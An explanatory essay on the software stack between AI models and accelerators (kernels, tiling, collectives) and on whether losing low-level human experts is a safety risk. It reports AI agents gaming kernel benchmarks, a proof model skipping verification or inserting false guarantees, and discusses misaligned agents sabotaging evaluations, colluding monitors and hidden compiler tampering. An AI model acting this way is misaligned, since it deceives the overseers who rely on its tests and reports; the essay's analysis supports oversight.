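# The small number of people who can write AI's low-level software, and what happens if it shrinks

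## The software between an AI model and its chips

The people who design an AI model write it in Python code that describes a long series of operations on tables of numbers. The chips that run the model execute machine instructions that multiply small blocks of numbers and move them around. Several layers of software, which engineers call the stack, turn the Python code into those instructions. The chips are accelerators, designed for the parallel arithmetic of AI models. The best known are Nvidia's and AMD's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

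Specialists wrote most of this software by hand. AI agents now write some of it too, which raises the question of whether having fewer specialists would matter. Answering that requires knowing what the layers do and which parts are hard.

### From a line of Python to the chip

The line `torch.log2(x)` computes the base-2 logarithm of every number in a table `x`. It uses one of the more than 2,000 operators in PyTorch, a framework (a library in which researchers define and run models). In PyTorch's default mode, when Python reaches the line, PyTorch looks up a ready-made program for that operation on the chip in use and launches it. Such a program is called a kernel, and is unrelated to the kernel of an operating system. According to *PyTorch 2* (Ansel, Yang and colleagues, 2024), researchers overwhelmingly prefer this mode because they can print intermediate values and debug a model like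 any other Python program.

The drawback is that PyTorch handles one operator at a time. If the next line adds 1 to the result, the first kernel writes the whole table to the accelerator's main memory and the second kernel reads it all back.

A graph compiler removes much of that waste. It collects a series of operations into a graph, which records how results pass between them, and generates new code for the whole series. PyTorch's version is `torch.compile`, and the documentation page *torch.compiler* (2023) describes its main parts. TorchDynamo captures the graph from the running Python program. AOT Autograd adds the backward pass, the calculation used in training to work out how the model should change. TorchInductor then generates the code. Google's counterpart, XLA, does the same job for the framework JAX.

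Ansel and colleagues trace how the compiler TorchInductor handles `log2`. It first rewrites the operation as a natural logarithm times a constant, 1.4427, so that it has fewer basic operations to handle. It then describes the work as a loop over elements and looks for neighbouring operations to merge ("fuse") into the same loop, ranking the candidates partly by the memory traffic each merger would save. The result is a kernel of about ten lines in Triton, a Python-like kernel language. The kernel loads a block of numbers, takes their logarithms, multiplies them by the constant and stores the results. Across more than 180 models on an Nvidia A100, Ansel and colleagues measured an average speedup of 2.27 times for running models and 1.41 times for training them.

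For matrix multiplication, however, TorchInductor fills in templates that mix generated code with handwritten Triton, and many programs call a vendor's library, such as Nvidia's cuBLAS. Automatic compilation therefore still depends on kernel code that people wrote by hand. Yu, Zang and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* that when compilers search for fast kernels, people still design the search space and the search rules.

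Below the kernel comes the vendor's compiler. On Nvidia hardware the kernel first becomes PTX, an assembly-like language that Nvidia documents, and then a closed Nvidia program called `ptxas` translates the PTX into SASS, the machine instructions of one particular generation of chips. A real PTX instruction for the H100, the Nvidia accelerator that went on sale in 2022, looks like this:

`wgmma.mma_async.sync.aligned.m64n16k16.f32.bf16.bf16`

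This instruction multiplies a 64 × 16 block of 16-bit numbers by a 16 × 16 block and adds the product to a running total in 32-bit numbers. The `async` means that the program can do other work in the meantime. Blackwell, the next generation, has a new family of matrix instructions, and some terms differ between PTX and SASS. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, the mode in which two cores share their inputs is called `cta_group::2` in PTX and `2CTA` in SASS.

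Two other pieces of software work alongside this chain. A communication library, such as Nvidia's NCCL, moves data between accelerators. A training framework, such as Nvidia's Megatron-LM, divides a model among the accelerators and runs the training steps.

### Why moving data often costs more than arithmetic

How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About GPUs* describes a modern GPU as a set of cores that specialise in matrix multiplication, attached to fast memory. An H100 has 132 such cores, and its memory comes in levels that get smaller and faster as they get closer to the arithmetic:

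- Main memory (HBM) holds 80 GB and delivers 3.35 TB a second.
- The L2 cache holds 50 MB. All the cores share it, and it keeps recently used data automatically.
- Each core has 256 KB of on-chip memory. Part of it is a cache and part is "shared memory", a scratch space that the kernel's author has to fill and empty explicitly.
- Each core also has 65,536 registers, another 256 KB, which the hardware divides among the threads running there. Modular, a company that makes a rival programming language for GPUs, calls registers the fastest storage on the chip.

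A short calculation shows how much the levels matter. It comes from *All About Rooflines* (2025), a chapter of How To Scale Your Model, an online book by Austin, Douglas and colleagues at Google DeepMind. An operation takes time for arithmetic (operations divided by the chip's arithmetic rate) and time for moving data (bytes divided by bandwidth). A good kernel does both at once, so the total time can approach the longer of the two but never fall below it. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and fetch 3.35 trillion bytes a second from main memory. A kernel therefore has to do about 295 operations for every byte it fetches, or the arithmetic units will be idle some of the time.

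Many computations do far fewer than the 295 operations per byte that an H100 needs to reach its peak speed. The dot product of two long vectors, which multiplies the entries pairwise and adds up the results, does half an operation per byte, so an H100 would reach less than 0.2% of its peak. The threshold also changes from one chip generation to the next. A table from the cloud company Modal puts it at 156 operations per byte for the A100, 295 for the H100 and 281 for the B200, a Blackwell chip. A kernel that kept an A100 busy can therefore leave an H100 idle much of the time.

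### One multiplication, worked through

Matrix multiplication can use far more of a chip's computing power than a dot product can, because it uses every number many times. Variants of it took over 83% of the running time when Taha, Liu and Wang (2025), in *Matrix Multiplication on Blackwell*, profiled Llama 8B, a small language model, on two B200s.

Suppose a kernel has to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers, A and B. Each entry of the result is the dot product of a row of A and a column of B, which takes 4,096 multiplications and as many additions. The result has about 16.8 million entries, so the kernel has to do 137 billion operations. An H100 running at its peak rate would finish them in 0.14 milliseconds. Each matrix takes up only 34 MB.

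The obvious kernel gives each entry of the result to one thread, which walks along its row and its column. If every number came from main memory each time a thread used it, each of the 68.7 billion multiply-and-add steps would fetch two numbers of two bytes. That is 275 GB, and at 3.35 TB a second it takes 82 milliseconds, nearly 600 times as long as the arithmetic. (In practice the caches catch many of the repeats, so the real figure is less bad.)

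Tiling is the standard remedy. The kernel divides the result into 1,024 tiles of 128 × 128 entries and gives each tile to a group of threads on one core. To compute its tile, the group needs 128 rows of A and 128 columns of B, about 1 MB of each. That is too much for the core's shared memory, so the group loads a thin slice of both, multiplies the slices, adds the products to running totals in registers and moves on to the next slices. Each number loaded into shared memory is now used in 128 multiplications instead of one. Total traffic falls by a factor of 128, to 1,024 × 2.1 MB, or about 2.1 GB.

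That still takes 0.64 milliseconds, more than four times as long as the arithmetic. Larger tiles allow more operations per byte. The number for a tile of height *m* and width *n* is *mn*/(*m* + *n*), which is 64 for a 128 × 128 tile. But a square tile would have to be about 590 entries wide to reach 295, and its running totals alone would take up 1.4 MB, over five times what a core's registers hold. So the kernel has to get the rest of the saving from the L2 cache, by making sure that cores working at the same time need the same rows and columns.

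*Outperforming cuBLAS on H100*, a programmer's worklog, covers this case, with the same matrix size and number length on an H100, and gives the speed after each change. cuBLAS reached 716 teraflops, or 716 trillion operations a second.

| What changed | Teraflops |
| --- | --- |
| Tiled kernel designed for an older GPU | 32 |
| Tensor cores, and a hardware unit that loads tiles | 317 |
| Tiles of 128 × 128 | 423 |
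| Loads overlapped with arithmetic | 498 |
| Tiles of 128 × 256, with two groups of threads on each | 610 |
| More registers for the threads that do the arithmetic | 631 |
| Stores overlapped too, and tiles reordered for the L2 cache | 660 |
| A faster way for threads to wait for each other | 704 |
| Pairs of cores sharing loads | 734 |
| Smaller changes to how results reach memory, and a better tile order | 764 |

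The largest gain comes from tensor cores, units inside each core that multiply whole blocks in one instruction (the `wgmma` instruction above). With tensor cores in use, the author measured 1,415 clock cycles to load a slice and 703 to multiply it, so the tensor cores spent most of each round waiting. The fix was to split the threads into producers, which only load slices into a queue, and consumers, which only multiply the slices in that queue.

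Two of the steps at first reduced speed. When the author enlarged the tiles to 128 × 256, speed fell from 498 to 123 teraflops. The tile's running totals took up 256 registers per thread, the most a thread can have on this chip, so the compiler had to keep moving values out to memory and back. Dividing the tile between two groups of threads fixed this. Later, overlapping the stores cut the speed to 400 teraflops, because cores were now working on far-apart tiles that had little data in common. When the tiles were processed in a better order, the L2 cache served 83% of requests. By rough arithmetic, that leaves about 0.3 GB to fetch from main memory, which takes less time than the multiplication. The author could not fully explain the gain from shifting registers between threads, but offered a theory and asked readers for others.

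These changes make the kernel faster without changing what it computes. Its lead over cuBLAS shrinks from 7% to 1.5% at 8,192 × 8,192, because the chip reaches its power limit, and the author did not try to cover the many awkward matrix shapes that cuBLAS handles. The kernel would also have to be reworked for the next chip, Blackwell, which keeps the running totals in a new kind of memory, so the loop must be arranged differently. On a B200, Taha and colleagues started again from a four-line kernel that reached 5 teraflops, against 1,763 for cuBLAS. In *Modern GPU Matmul Optimization* (2026), Trifonov compares a naive version of three lines with a version of a thousand lines that saturates a GPU.

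### Splitting a model over many accelerators

Large models do not fit on one accelerator, and training them on one would take too long even if they did. Training frameworks split the work across many accelerators in four main ways, and large runs usually combine several.

In data parallelism, each accelerator or group of accelerators holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the training examples. After each step, the accelerators have to combine their gradients, the lists of adjustments each has computed, so that the copies of the model stay identical.

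Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across accelerators. Each accelerator multiplies its part, and they combine the partial results inside every layer. This takes a lot of communication, so the links between the accelerators must be very fast.

With pipeline parallelism, each accelerator holds consecutive layers of the model and passes its output to the next accelerator. Some accelerators are idle while the pipeline fills and empties.

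Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called "experts", and pass each piece of text through only a few of them. Different accelerators hold different experts, so the software has to send each piece of text to the right accelerators and bring the results back.

Splitting a matrix multiplication between chips can make it slower, because the chips have to exchange results. In an example from *How To Scale Your Model*, two TPUs each multiply half of both matrices and then exchange partial sums over a link of 45 GB a second. With that chip's figures, one TPU would need 0.70 milliseconds for the arithmetic in the same 4,096 × 4,096 multiplication. Two would need 0.35 each, but exchanging the partial sums would take 0.75, so the pair would finish later. In this set-up, the arithmetic takes longer than the exchange only when the dimension split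 between the chips exceeds about 8,755. Such choices arise throughout large-scale training. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, Hugging Face's guide to the subject, treats it as trading computation, communication and memory against each other. For instance, discarding intermediate results saves memory but requires computing them again later.

These exchanges are called collective communication. The most familiar is all-reduce, in which each device starts with its own list of numbers and ends up with the sum of all the lists. Data parallelism uses it to combine gradients. If each device sent its whole list to every other device, it would send N − 1 copies, where N is the number of devices. In ring all-reduce, each device sends the equivalent of fewer than two copies.

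The devices form a ring, and each cuts its list into N equal chunks. In the first phase every device sends one chunk to its right-hand neighbour, which adds it to its own copy of that chunk and passes the sum on at the next step. After N − 1 steps each device holds one chunk that contains everybody's contribution. In the second phase the finished chunks travel round the ring for another N − 1 steps, until every device has all of them. Each device has then sent 2(N − 1) chunks, each 1/N of the list, so for a list of size S:

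data sent per device = 2(N − 1)/N × S

In a ring, each device sends 1.5 times the size of the gradient list when there are 4 devices and 1.75 times when there are 8, and the multiple stays below 2 however many devices join. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 16-bit gradients, the list is 20 GB, so each of 8 devices sends 35 GB, which takes about 0.8 seconds over a link that carries 45 GB per second. But the number of steps grows with the number of devices, and a ring of 1,000 needs 1,998 steps. Each step adds a small fixed delay, so NCCL also offers tree-shaped patterns that take fewer steps. A training framework tries to send this data while the devices are computing, much as the producer threads fetch data during computation inside a single kernel.

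### Using the stack and writing it

Hardly anyone who trains or runs a model needs to know any of this. A researcher adds one line to call `torch.compile`, sets a few numbers that control how the training framework splits the model, and benefits from tiles, queues and rings that other people worked out. Ansel and colleagues say they wrote TorchInductor in Python because most PyTorch users are most comfortable in that language and the Python parts of PyTorch attract far more outside contributions than the C++ parts. The newsletter essay *Do AI Agents Make ML Compilers Obsolete?* (2026) describes two groups with different skills: researchers who think in layers and loss functions, and kernel engineers who think in threads and shared memory.

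Tools for writing kernels differ in how long they take to learn and how much of the chip's performance they can reach. Tri Dao, who created the widely used attention kernel FlashAttention, gave rough figures in a talk, *DSL for GPU Kernels & Automatic Kernel Authoring with LLMs* (Dao, 2025). He put the time to get started at hours to days for `torch.compile`, days to weeks for Triton, and weeks to months for CuTe DSL, a language that exposes more of the hardware. For kernels where arithmetic is the bottleneck, he estimated that they reach about 70–80%, 80–90% and 100% of full performance, respectively. These look like a practitioner's estimates, and the times cover only learning to use a tool, not building one. Someone who has learned Triton can write a kernel, but still relies on Triton's compiler, which other people had to write, to place the data and schedule the threads.

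"Low-level experts" here means people who can write kernels, compilers, communication libraries, training frameworks or numerics code (the code that controls rounding error) from scratch. The group has no sharp boundary. *Outperforming cuBLAS on H100* describes a kernel written by a hobbyist who had only recently taken up the subject, learning from public lectures and other people's worklogs. It beat Nvidia's library at several sizes of square matrix, but not all. "From scratch" in this case meant writing a single C++ file on top of Nvidia's compiler, with cuBLAS as a speed target. Someone who can do that cannot necessarily write `ptxas` or NCCL, and most compiler engineers would need time to write a competitive matrix kernel for an unfamiliar chip.

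## The argument that losing these experts is a safety risk

Engineers worried about losing hands-on skill long before AI could write code. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, discussed chemical plants and aircraft in which a computer ran the process and a person had to step in when something went wrong. She argued that only someone who controls the process all the time can take over well, and automation takes that practice away.

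Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner again. Operators also tend to have to take over when the process is behaving strangely, which calls for more skill than usual. People can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. And the designers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, so the operator cannot properly check those decisions. Bainbridge called checking them "an impossible task". The problem stays hidden with the first operators of an automated plant, because they learned the work by hand. She reported a concern that such plants were "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have".

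The argument about low-level experts puts them in the operators' place. The computer's place goes to coding agents, AI systems that write, run, measure and revise code over many steps with little human input. The fit is imperfect, since a plant operator may have minutes to react and a kernel engineer usually has days. The argument has five premises:

1. Few people can write the stack's hardest parts from scratch, and a few employers have most of them.
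2. AI-written code takes away the work through which newcomers join this group and its members keep their skills.
3. Much of their knowledge is tacit, meaning that they use it but nobody has written it down.
4. Tests and AI reviewers cannot fully replace people who understand the code.
5. Situations will arise in which people have to audit, debug or rebuild the stack without an AI they trust.

If all five premises hold, AI developers who let the group shrink are giving up a safeguard that they will one day need and cannot quickly get back. Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants, and most of the other writers quoted here are concerned with AI research in general. This section combines their points into one argument about low-level experts, and a person can accept one premise without accepting the rest.

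### What each premise contributes

The loss would be fast because the group is small. If a handful of companies employ most of the people who can write a compiler for an accelerator, a few hiring decisions could halve their number. General writing on automation cannot settle how many such people there are. If many thousands can do the work, the argument still describes a decline, but one slow enough for somebody to notice and hire people back.

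A small group can last for generations, so the argument also needs a reason for this one to shrink. The reason is that people get less practice as AI writes more of the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its AI model, Claude, wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a company statement that the share was over 90% by November. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and neither separates kernels or compilers from other code. Anthropic expects that once AI-written code is as good as its engineers' code, "humans will stop writing code entirely" and only review it.

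Anthropic describes an incident, close to low-level work, in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days. The company clearly gained, but an engineer who spent those days searching would have learned more about how the cluster fails. Beginners may not get the chance to learn this way at all. Noam Brown of OpenAI told the reporter Palazzolo that for most tasks he would choose the model GPT-5.6 over a human research intern.

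Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, make the same point about AI research as a whole. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, they write that people could lose "both the opportunities and expertise needed to identify and fix problems" as they do less of the work. This would not happen if agents left people enough hard problems, or if people learned as much by directing agents as by doing the work themselves. New experts would then replace old ones as before, and the only remaining worry would be that there are already too few.

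Whether a lost skill can come back depends on how much of it is tacit. Bainbridge argued that an operator's knowledge of a process "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness", and that people taught it only in a classroom will not understand or remember much of it. Kernel work also depends partly on tacit knowledge. The person who wrote the H100 kernel described earlier could not fully explain one of its speedups.

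Colleagues often pass on this kind of knowledge through small favours. One Anthropic employee says that requests such as help with getting a script to run now go to Claude, which is faster, and calls each of them "a lost bid for human collaboration". If papers, manuals and code comments instead hold nearly everything that matters, a company can train new experts when it needs them, and losing the current ones only causes a delay. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) suggests two months as a reasonable time for a team to regain its understanding of an important system after an expert leaves. That is realistic only if the team can work out what it doesn't know from what the expert left behind.

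People need to understand kernels because tests can't settle whether a kernel is right. Bodkin and colleagues write that approval of AI-written output without comprehension "is meaningless". They examined code changes in open-source AI projects and found that human reviewers left roughly half as many comments per thousand lines in mid-2026 as in early 2024. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's output of code rose by 183%. Comments are a rough measure of attention, since cleaner code would also attract fewer of them, but reviewers clearly have much more to read. Bodkin and colleagues also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

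AI reviewers can take over some of that reading. Anthropic found that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warn that AI monitors may have the same blind spots as the agents they watch, or even collude with them. Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI systems an unsolved problem. If it were solved, or if tests were good enough, human experts would have little left to audit or debug, and would matter only where no trustworthy AI was available.

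The other four premises describe the decline of a craft. That decline threatens safety only if people will someday need the craft and have no AI they can rely on to do the work. They might need to audit the stack, judging whether the code does only what it should, because they suspect that the agents that wrote it are misaligned (pursuing goals that their developers did not intend). Pistillo and colleagues point out that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. People might also need to debug a known fault in the stack while the agents that would normally help run on the same stack and are affected by the same fault. If they trusted neither the code nor the agents that wrote it, they would have to rebuild the stack themselves.

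### Why this layer and not other software

A bug in low-level AI software can have wider effects than a bug in most other software, because every model a company trains runs on it, and so does every evaluation and AI monitor of those models. One bad kernel can therefore affect both a model and the checks on it.

A fault in a kernel can also change what a model computes without changing its weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model. In the tiled matrix multiplication described earlier, a kernel that loads slices 64 entries deep needs exactly 64 slices for rows of 4,096 numbers. If the rows are 4,100 numbers long and the kernel's author forgot to handle the remainder, the kernel adds up the first 4,096 products and drops the last four. If the products are of similar size and have random signs, their sum grows with the square root of their number, so the missing part is typically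 about √4 / √4,100, or 3%, of the right answer.

Neither a test on matrices of size 4,096 or 8,192 nor a check for tampered weights would find the error. Some matrix dimensions depend on the length of the user's text, so the error could come and go from one prompt to the next. A careful tester would also try 4,100, but that takes knowing that tiled kernels tend to fail on sizes that don't divide evenly into tiles. This example is hypothetical and doesn't show how often such faults get into real models.

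Pistillo and colleagues treat kernel work as comparatively harmless. They write that an agent that optimises kernels "can only make operational decisions about how efficiently AI models run", while an automated researcher could shape how its successor is trained and evaluated. That is true as long as the kernels are correct, but a wrong kernel alters the computation in training and evaluation too. The safety argument for keeping low-level experts depends on this exception.

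Training makes the problem worse because it adjusts the weights to whatever the kernels compute, so it may partly compensate for a small, consistent error. Bainbridge described a similar effect in automatic control, which can "camouflage" a failing system by correcting for it until the failure is too large to control. Bodkin and colleagues note that developers may not be able to detect a flaw once it has passed into a trained model, and that removing it means retraining the model.

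### Three kinds of harm

An undetected fault can arise by accident, and its effect on safety would be indirect. Suppose a company evaluates a model with one kernel and serves it to customers with another, and one of the two is wrong. The company has then tested a different computation from the one its customers get. Low-level experts help mainly by noticing odd numbers and knowing where to look for the cause.

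Deliberate alteration is harder to catch, because an author who knows the tests can write code that passes them. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned AI systems could "poison" the development of their successors. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which an agent influences training so that the next model shares its goals, and also sabotages the evaluations that would have revealed this. The next model then does the same with greater ability. They are concerned with targets such as training data and the models that score answers during training, but an AI system could also tamper with the software stack. A compiler could insert a change into every kernel it translates. An engineer who read the kernels' source code would find nothing, because the change would exist only in the machine instructions. To find it, someone would have to read those instructions and know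 what the compiler should have produced.

People already check little of AI agents' work. According to Anthropic figures cited by Pistillo and colleagues, the company's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. They say nobody has published such a test of the human reviewers.

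Dependence on AI could do harm even if all the code were correct and every agent well behaved, because companies would lose a lot of speed if they stopped using it. Pistillo and colleagues base this point on Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If agents do a share *p* of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their usual pace, the whole process runs 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. Going from 50% to 60% automation raises the speed from 2 to 2.5 times the original, while going from 80% to 90% raises it from 5 to 10 times. The more a company has automated, the more speed it gives up by keeping the next task for people. At 90%, a return to manual work would cut its speed to a tenth, or even lower if its engineers can no longer work as fast as they used to.

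A team can lose this expertise without anyone deciding that it should. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the main systems of society through ordinary incentives, without a sudden leap in AI or openly hostile machines. The paper is about whole societies, but its reasoning also applies to an engineering team. Each time a manager gives a kernel to an AI agent, the choice is sensible, but after enough of these choices nobody on the team can write one. OpenAI has warned of a similar outcome for AI research as a whole, with people "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand" (quoted by Pistillo and colleagues).

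Bainbridge advised shutting down a failing process automatically where that is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight cannot be shut down, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it. AI development today looks more like the first case, since a company can stop a training run. Anthropic says it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Such a pause would not by itself require anyone to give up the agents already in use. But if a company stopped because it distrusted those agents, its engineers would have to keep the stack working without them, and a company that no longer employed engineers with that skill would have to train some first.

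## The arguments that it is not

People give several reasons for thinking that low-level experts matter less than they once did. Some expect coding agents to do the experts' work, and some expect good tests to make reading the code unnecessary. Others argue that faults in this software do too little harm to count as a safety problem. These people were mostly discussing speed or chip sales, not answering the safety argument, so each point contradicts only some of that argument's five premises.

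### Agents supply the missing skill

If an agent can write a kernel as well as a specialist can, a company with few specialists can still have good kernels. A public contest at MLSys 2026, a research conference on machine-learning systems, tested whether agents can do this. FlashInfer (2026), a project that maintains kernels for running language models, asked teams of up to five people to submit kernels for Nvidia's B200. One track was for mixture-of-experts layers, and two were for less computationally demanding forms of attention, the step in which a model relates each piece of text to earlier ones. The organisers scored entries on correctness, speed and how often they beat FlashInfer's own kernels.

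Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* that a University of Washington team won three awards in the contest, which drew 245 submissions. In the track for gated delta nets, a less compute-intensive form of attention, the team's fully autonomous entry placed first and its human-steered entry second. The team also placed third in the sparse attention track with another autonomous entry. No human wrote or edited any of the code in these kernels. The team used two commercial agents interchangeably, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.5.

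The agent began with a Triton version of the kernel and checked it against a PyTorch reference. Once that version worked, the agent translated it into CUDA, Nvidia's lower-level language. It then ran a profiler, guessed what was slowing the kernel down, edited the code and measured again. In the human-steered mode, a person chose which optimization to try next, usually in one sentence such as "use tensor cores here", and did not open the source. In the autonomous mode, the agent made those choices too.

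FlashInfer's rules said that the organisers would evaluate kernels written by the machine alone separately from those written with a human helper. In the gated delta net track, the machine's first place alone and its second place with a helper therefore come from different rankings, and don't show which kernel was faster. Kamahori and colleagues call the contest an external check on their approach, but their group, SyFI Lab (2026), lists FlashInfer-Bench among its own papers. Contestants submitted and evaluated their kernels on that platform, so the team may have known the test better than its rivals did.

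Some of the steering also took skill. One of the team's instructions was to try warp specialisation, the split between producer and consumer threads in the H100 kernel described earlier, which a beginner would not know to suggest. The first place that agents won autonomously is better evidence of their ability, because nobody gave them such hints while they worked.

Philippe Tillet, who created Triton and now works at OpenAI, is the best-known specialist to have said something similar. In July 2026, during AMD's keynote *Advancing AI 2026* (2026), he told the audience they all knew how much "agents are taking over our jobs, in a sense, as kernel engineers". He said that agents had improved greatly in six months, and that AMD's open-source compiler had let OpenAI make its agents good at very low-level work too, down to the order of instructions in assembly. AMD (2026) left the remark about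 jobs out of its written account and described Codex, OpenAI's agent, as good at helping engineers write Triton.

AMD has its own reasons to welcome the change, since much existing AI software targets Nvidia's chips. Vamsi Boppana, who runs its AI group, said in the same keynote that AI-written kernels sometimes beat the most carefully hand-tuned ones. Another AMD vice president wrote in March that "agents are the great equalizer in software", according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD VP uses AI to create Radeon Linux userland driver in Python*. He had just used an agent to write a driver, the software through which programs control a chip, without opening his editor. Anthropic has made a similar claim about moving one of its models to AMD chips (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*).

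Some support comes from people who don't sell chips. Shan, Nishball and Xie write for SemiAnalysis, which tests AMD's software daily. In *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (2026), they say that agents let their team of "2.5 engineers" find and fix faults in open-source serving software at a pace that would have been impossible three to six months earlier. They credit the models' persistence more than their intelligence. They add that AMD's own engineers are now short of GPUs, partly because every agent needs chips to test its code.

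In this argument, agents do take over the work on which people used to learn (the second premise), as Tillet more or less said, but the experts' unwritten knowledge is not hard to replace (contrary to the third). An experiment by the cloud company Together also suggests that this knowledge is not hard to replace. *Make this forward pass as fast as possible* (Barber, 2026), a blog post by an engineer at Meta, reports that Together gave some agents strategies written by experts, and that these agents did worse than agents given only the sentence in the post's title (a forward pass is one run of the model from input to output). Providing a library of background knowledge also cut the speedup by 25–31% for the same optimisation time.

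Perhaps agents can learn through measurement what experts know from experience. This works for speed, because they can time every attempt. It works less well for a rare wrong result that no measurement happens to trigger.

The fifth premise is a bigger difficulty. It concerns situations in which people have no AI they trust, where a more skilful agent is no help and might even be better at hiding a change. So anyone who answers the safety argument by pointing to the agents' skill must also believe that a trustworthy agent will always be available. Tillet, Boppana, and Shan and colleagues don't make that claim.

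### What people still have to supervise

In the abstract of his invited MLSys talk, *When AI Starts Writing Systems Code*, Mark Saroufim calls kernels a strong target for AI because people can verify them and have a commercial reason to speed them up. But he writes that very few AI-generated kernels are reliable enough for production without significant human supervision.

*Three trends from MLSys 2026* (Dunn-OConnor, Zhang and Liu, 2026), a post on Modular's blog, describes the talk. Saroufim gave examples of novices who could place near the top of competitions with kernels written by their agents. He then showed agents cheating on benchmarks with code that would not work outside the test cases. He proposed "zero trust" verification, with tests thorough enough that nobody has to assume the author's good faith.

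AMD's developers have had to build defences against misleading test results. According to Shan and colleagues, the scoring system for GEAK, AMD's kernel-writing agent, at one point measured the original kernel instead of the agent's new version, and gave no warning. The developers fixed that and added a mode that discards any changes the agent makes to the test files. Another AMD tool looks for programs that simply print "PASS" and for kernels that get their speed by calling an already tuned library. Shan and colleagues conclude that kernels are easy to generate but their measured speeds are hard to trust.

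This helps explain how agents can win a contest while few of their kernels are fit for production. Contest organisers supply the task, the reference and the workloads. A company has to decide for itself what to test, and its kernel has to work with the rest of the system. Xing, Zhai and colleagues, who built the contest's platform, write in *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) that integrating AI-generated kernels into real inference systems "remains challenging".

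In Saroufim's view, the fourth premise was still true in May 2026, because human supervision was doing something that tests were not. Tillet sounded more confident two months later, but he gave no failure rate and didn't say how much checking OpenAI's engineers do before they use a kernel.

### Trust can move from the code to the oracle

In software testing, an oracle is any means of checking whether a program's output is right, such as a reference implementation, a tolerance, a set of tests or a proof. Stuart Sul and Chris Ré of Stanford University think that people with a good oracle can stop scrutinising the code itself. They develop ThunderKittens, a kernel language, and expect agents to make such languages, including their own, unnecessary.

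Sul and Ré begin their August 2026 essay, *Retire the Abstractions*, by recalling the megakernels they wrote the previous year, which are single kernels that do the work of many. They could not keep all the coordination between threads and chips in their heads, so they built a layer of C++ code to manage it. They still spent a couple of months on race conditions and deadlocks, in which threads interfere with each other's data or wait for each other forever.

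This year Sul and Ré built a megakernel for a mixture-of-experts model and deleted the layer. Agents wrote code for the target chip directly, from instructions that the two describe as incomplete and messy. The ideas still came from people. Sul and Ré say that no agent can yet produce a megakernel from one prompt, and that even for an ordinary matrix multiplication they have to tell the agent which PTX instructions to use and how to divide up the threads.

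They kept the oracle, which consists of reference implementations, limits on how far the numbers may differ from the reference, and their own intuition about what a kernel's timing chart should look like. They would now scrutinise the specification and the oracle instead of each change to the code. The code becomes disposable, and an agent can rewrite it for the next chip.

Sul and Ré argue that trusting an agent differs only in degree from trusting a compiler. Few people write the assembly that their programs run as. The compiler reorders and rewrites programmers' code in ways that no one on the team could identify, and programmers accepted this because the compiler was right more often than they were.

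If they are right, the fourth premise is false, because the oracle replaces the reader of the code. But agents differ from compilers in ways that weaken the comparison. A compiler applies the same rules to every program, so fixing a bug that one user finds helps every user. People wrote those rules and can explain them, and the people who can do so are some of the low-level experts whose numbers may shrink. An agent may write different code each time it gets the same request, and it may exploit a weakness in the tests, which a compiler cannot do.

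Sul and Ré raise three reservations themselves:

- **No shared surface for review.** Ten teams that use ThunderKittens all test the same building blocks, and the benefit accumulates. Ten teams that generate their own megakernels have ten unrelated sets of problems.
- **No shared oracle.** Somebody has to write the tests for a megakernel, and something has to check those tests. Where nobody knows what the oracle should be, Sul and Ré would keep the old layers.
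- **Authors who are already trained.** They removed abstractions in a field they knew deeply, and abstractions also teach newcomers. They can't say whether an agent would fill the gaps as well for a beginner, and allow that they may have described "a comfortable position for people who are already trained".

The last reservation is a large concession. Intuition about timing charts is tacit knowledge, so part of this oracle exists only in the heads of two people who learned to write kernels by hand. Their method reduces the hours of expert work but still requires experts, and the essay includes no method for training their successors.

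The developers of TVM, an open-source compiler for AI models, are working on the other two problems. Barber reports that they want to keep a common form in which tools can inspect any program. They have built checkers for memory access and synchronisation, and have defined the common form in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. They describe a future in which a compiler might no longer compile anything, but people would still need its machinery to verify programs. However, the code that is easiest to check may not be the fastest. Together's agents reached higher speeds when they could work on the source code directly, because the intermediate form could not express some optimisations.

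Even when code comes with a proof, someone has to check exactly what the proof establishes. Dunn-OConnor and colleagues describe another MLSys keynote, in which Lidong Zhou presented Nanvix, a small operating-system core with AI-generated specifications and proofs. On a benchmark of 150 proof tasks, a small model trained for the purpose passed 91.3%, up from 2% for an older general model. When the model could not finish a proof, it sometimes marked the code so that the verifier would skip it, or inserted a false statement about what the code guarantees.

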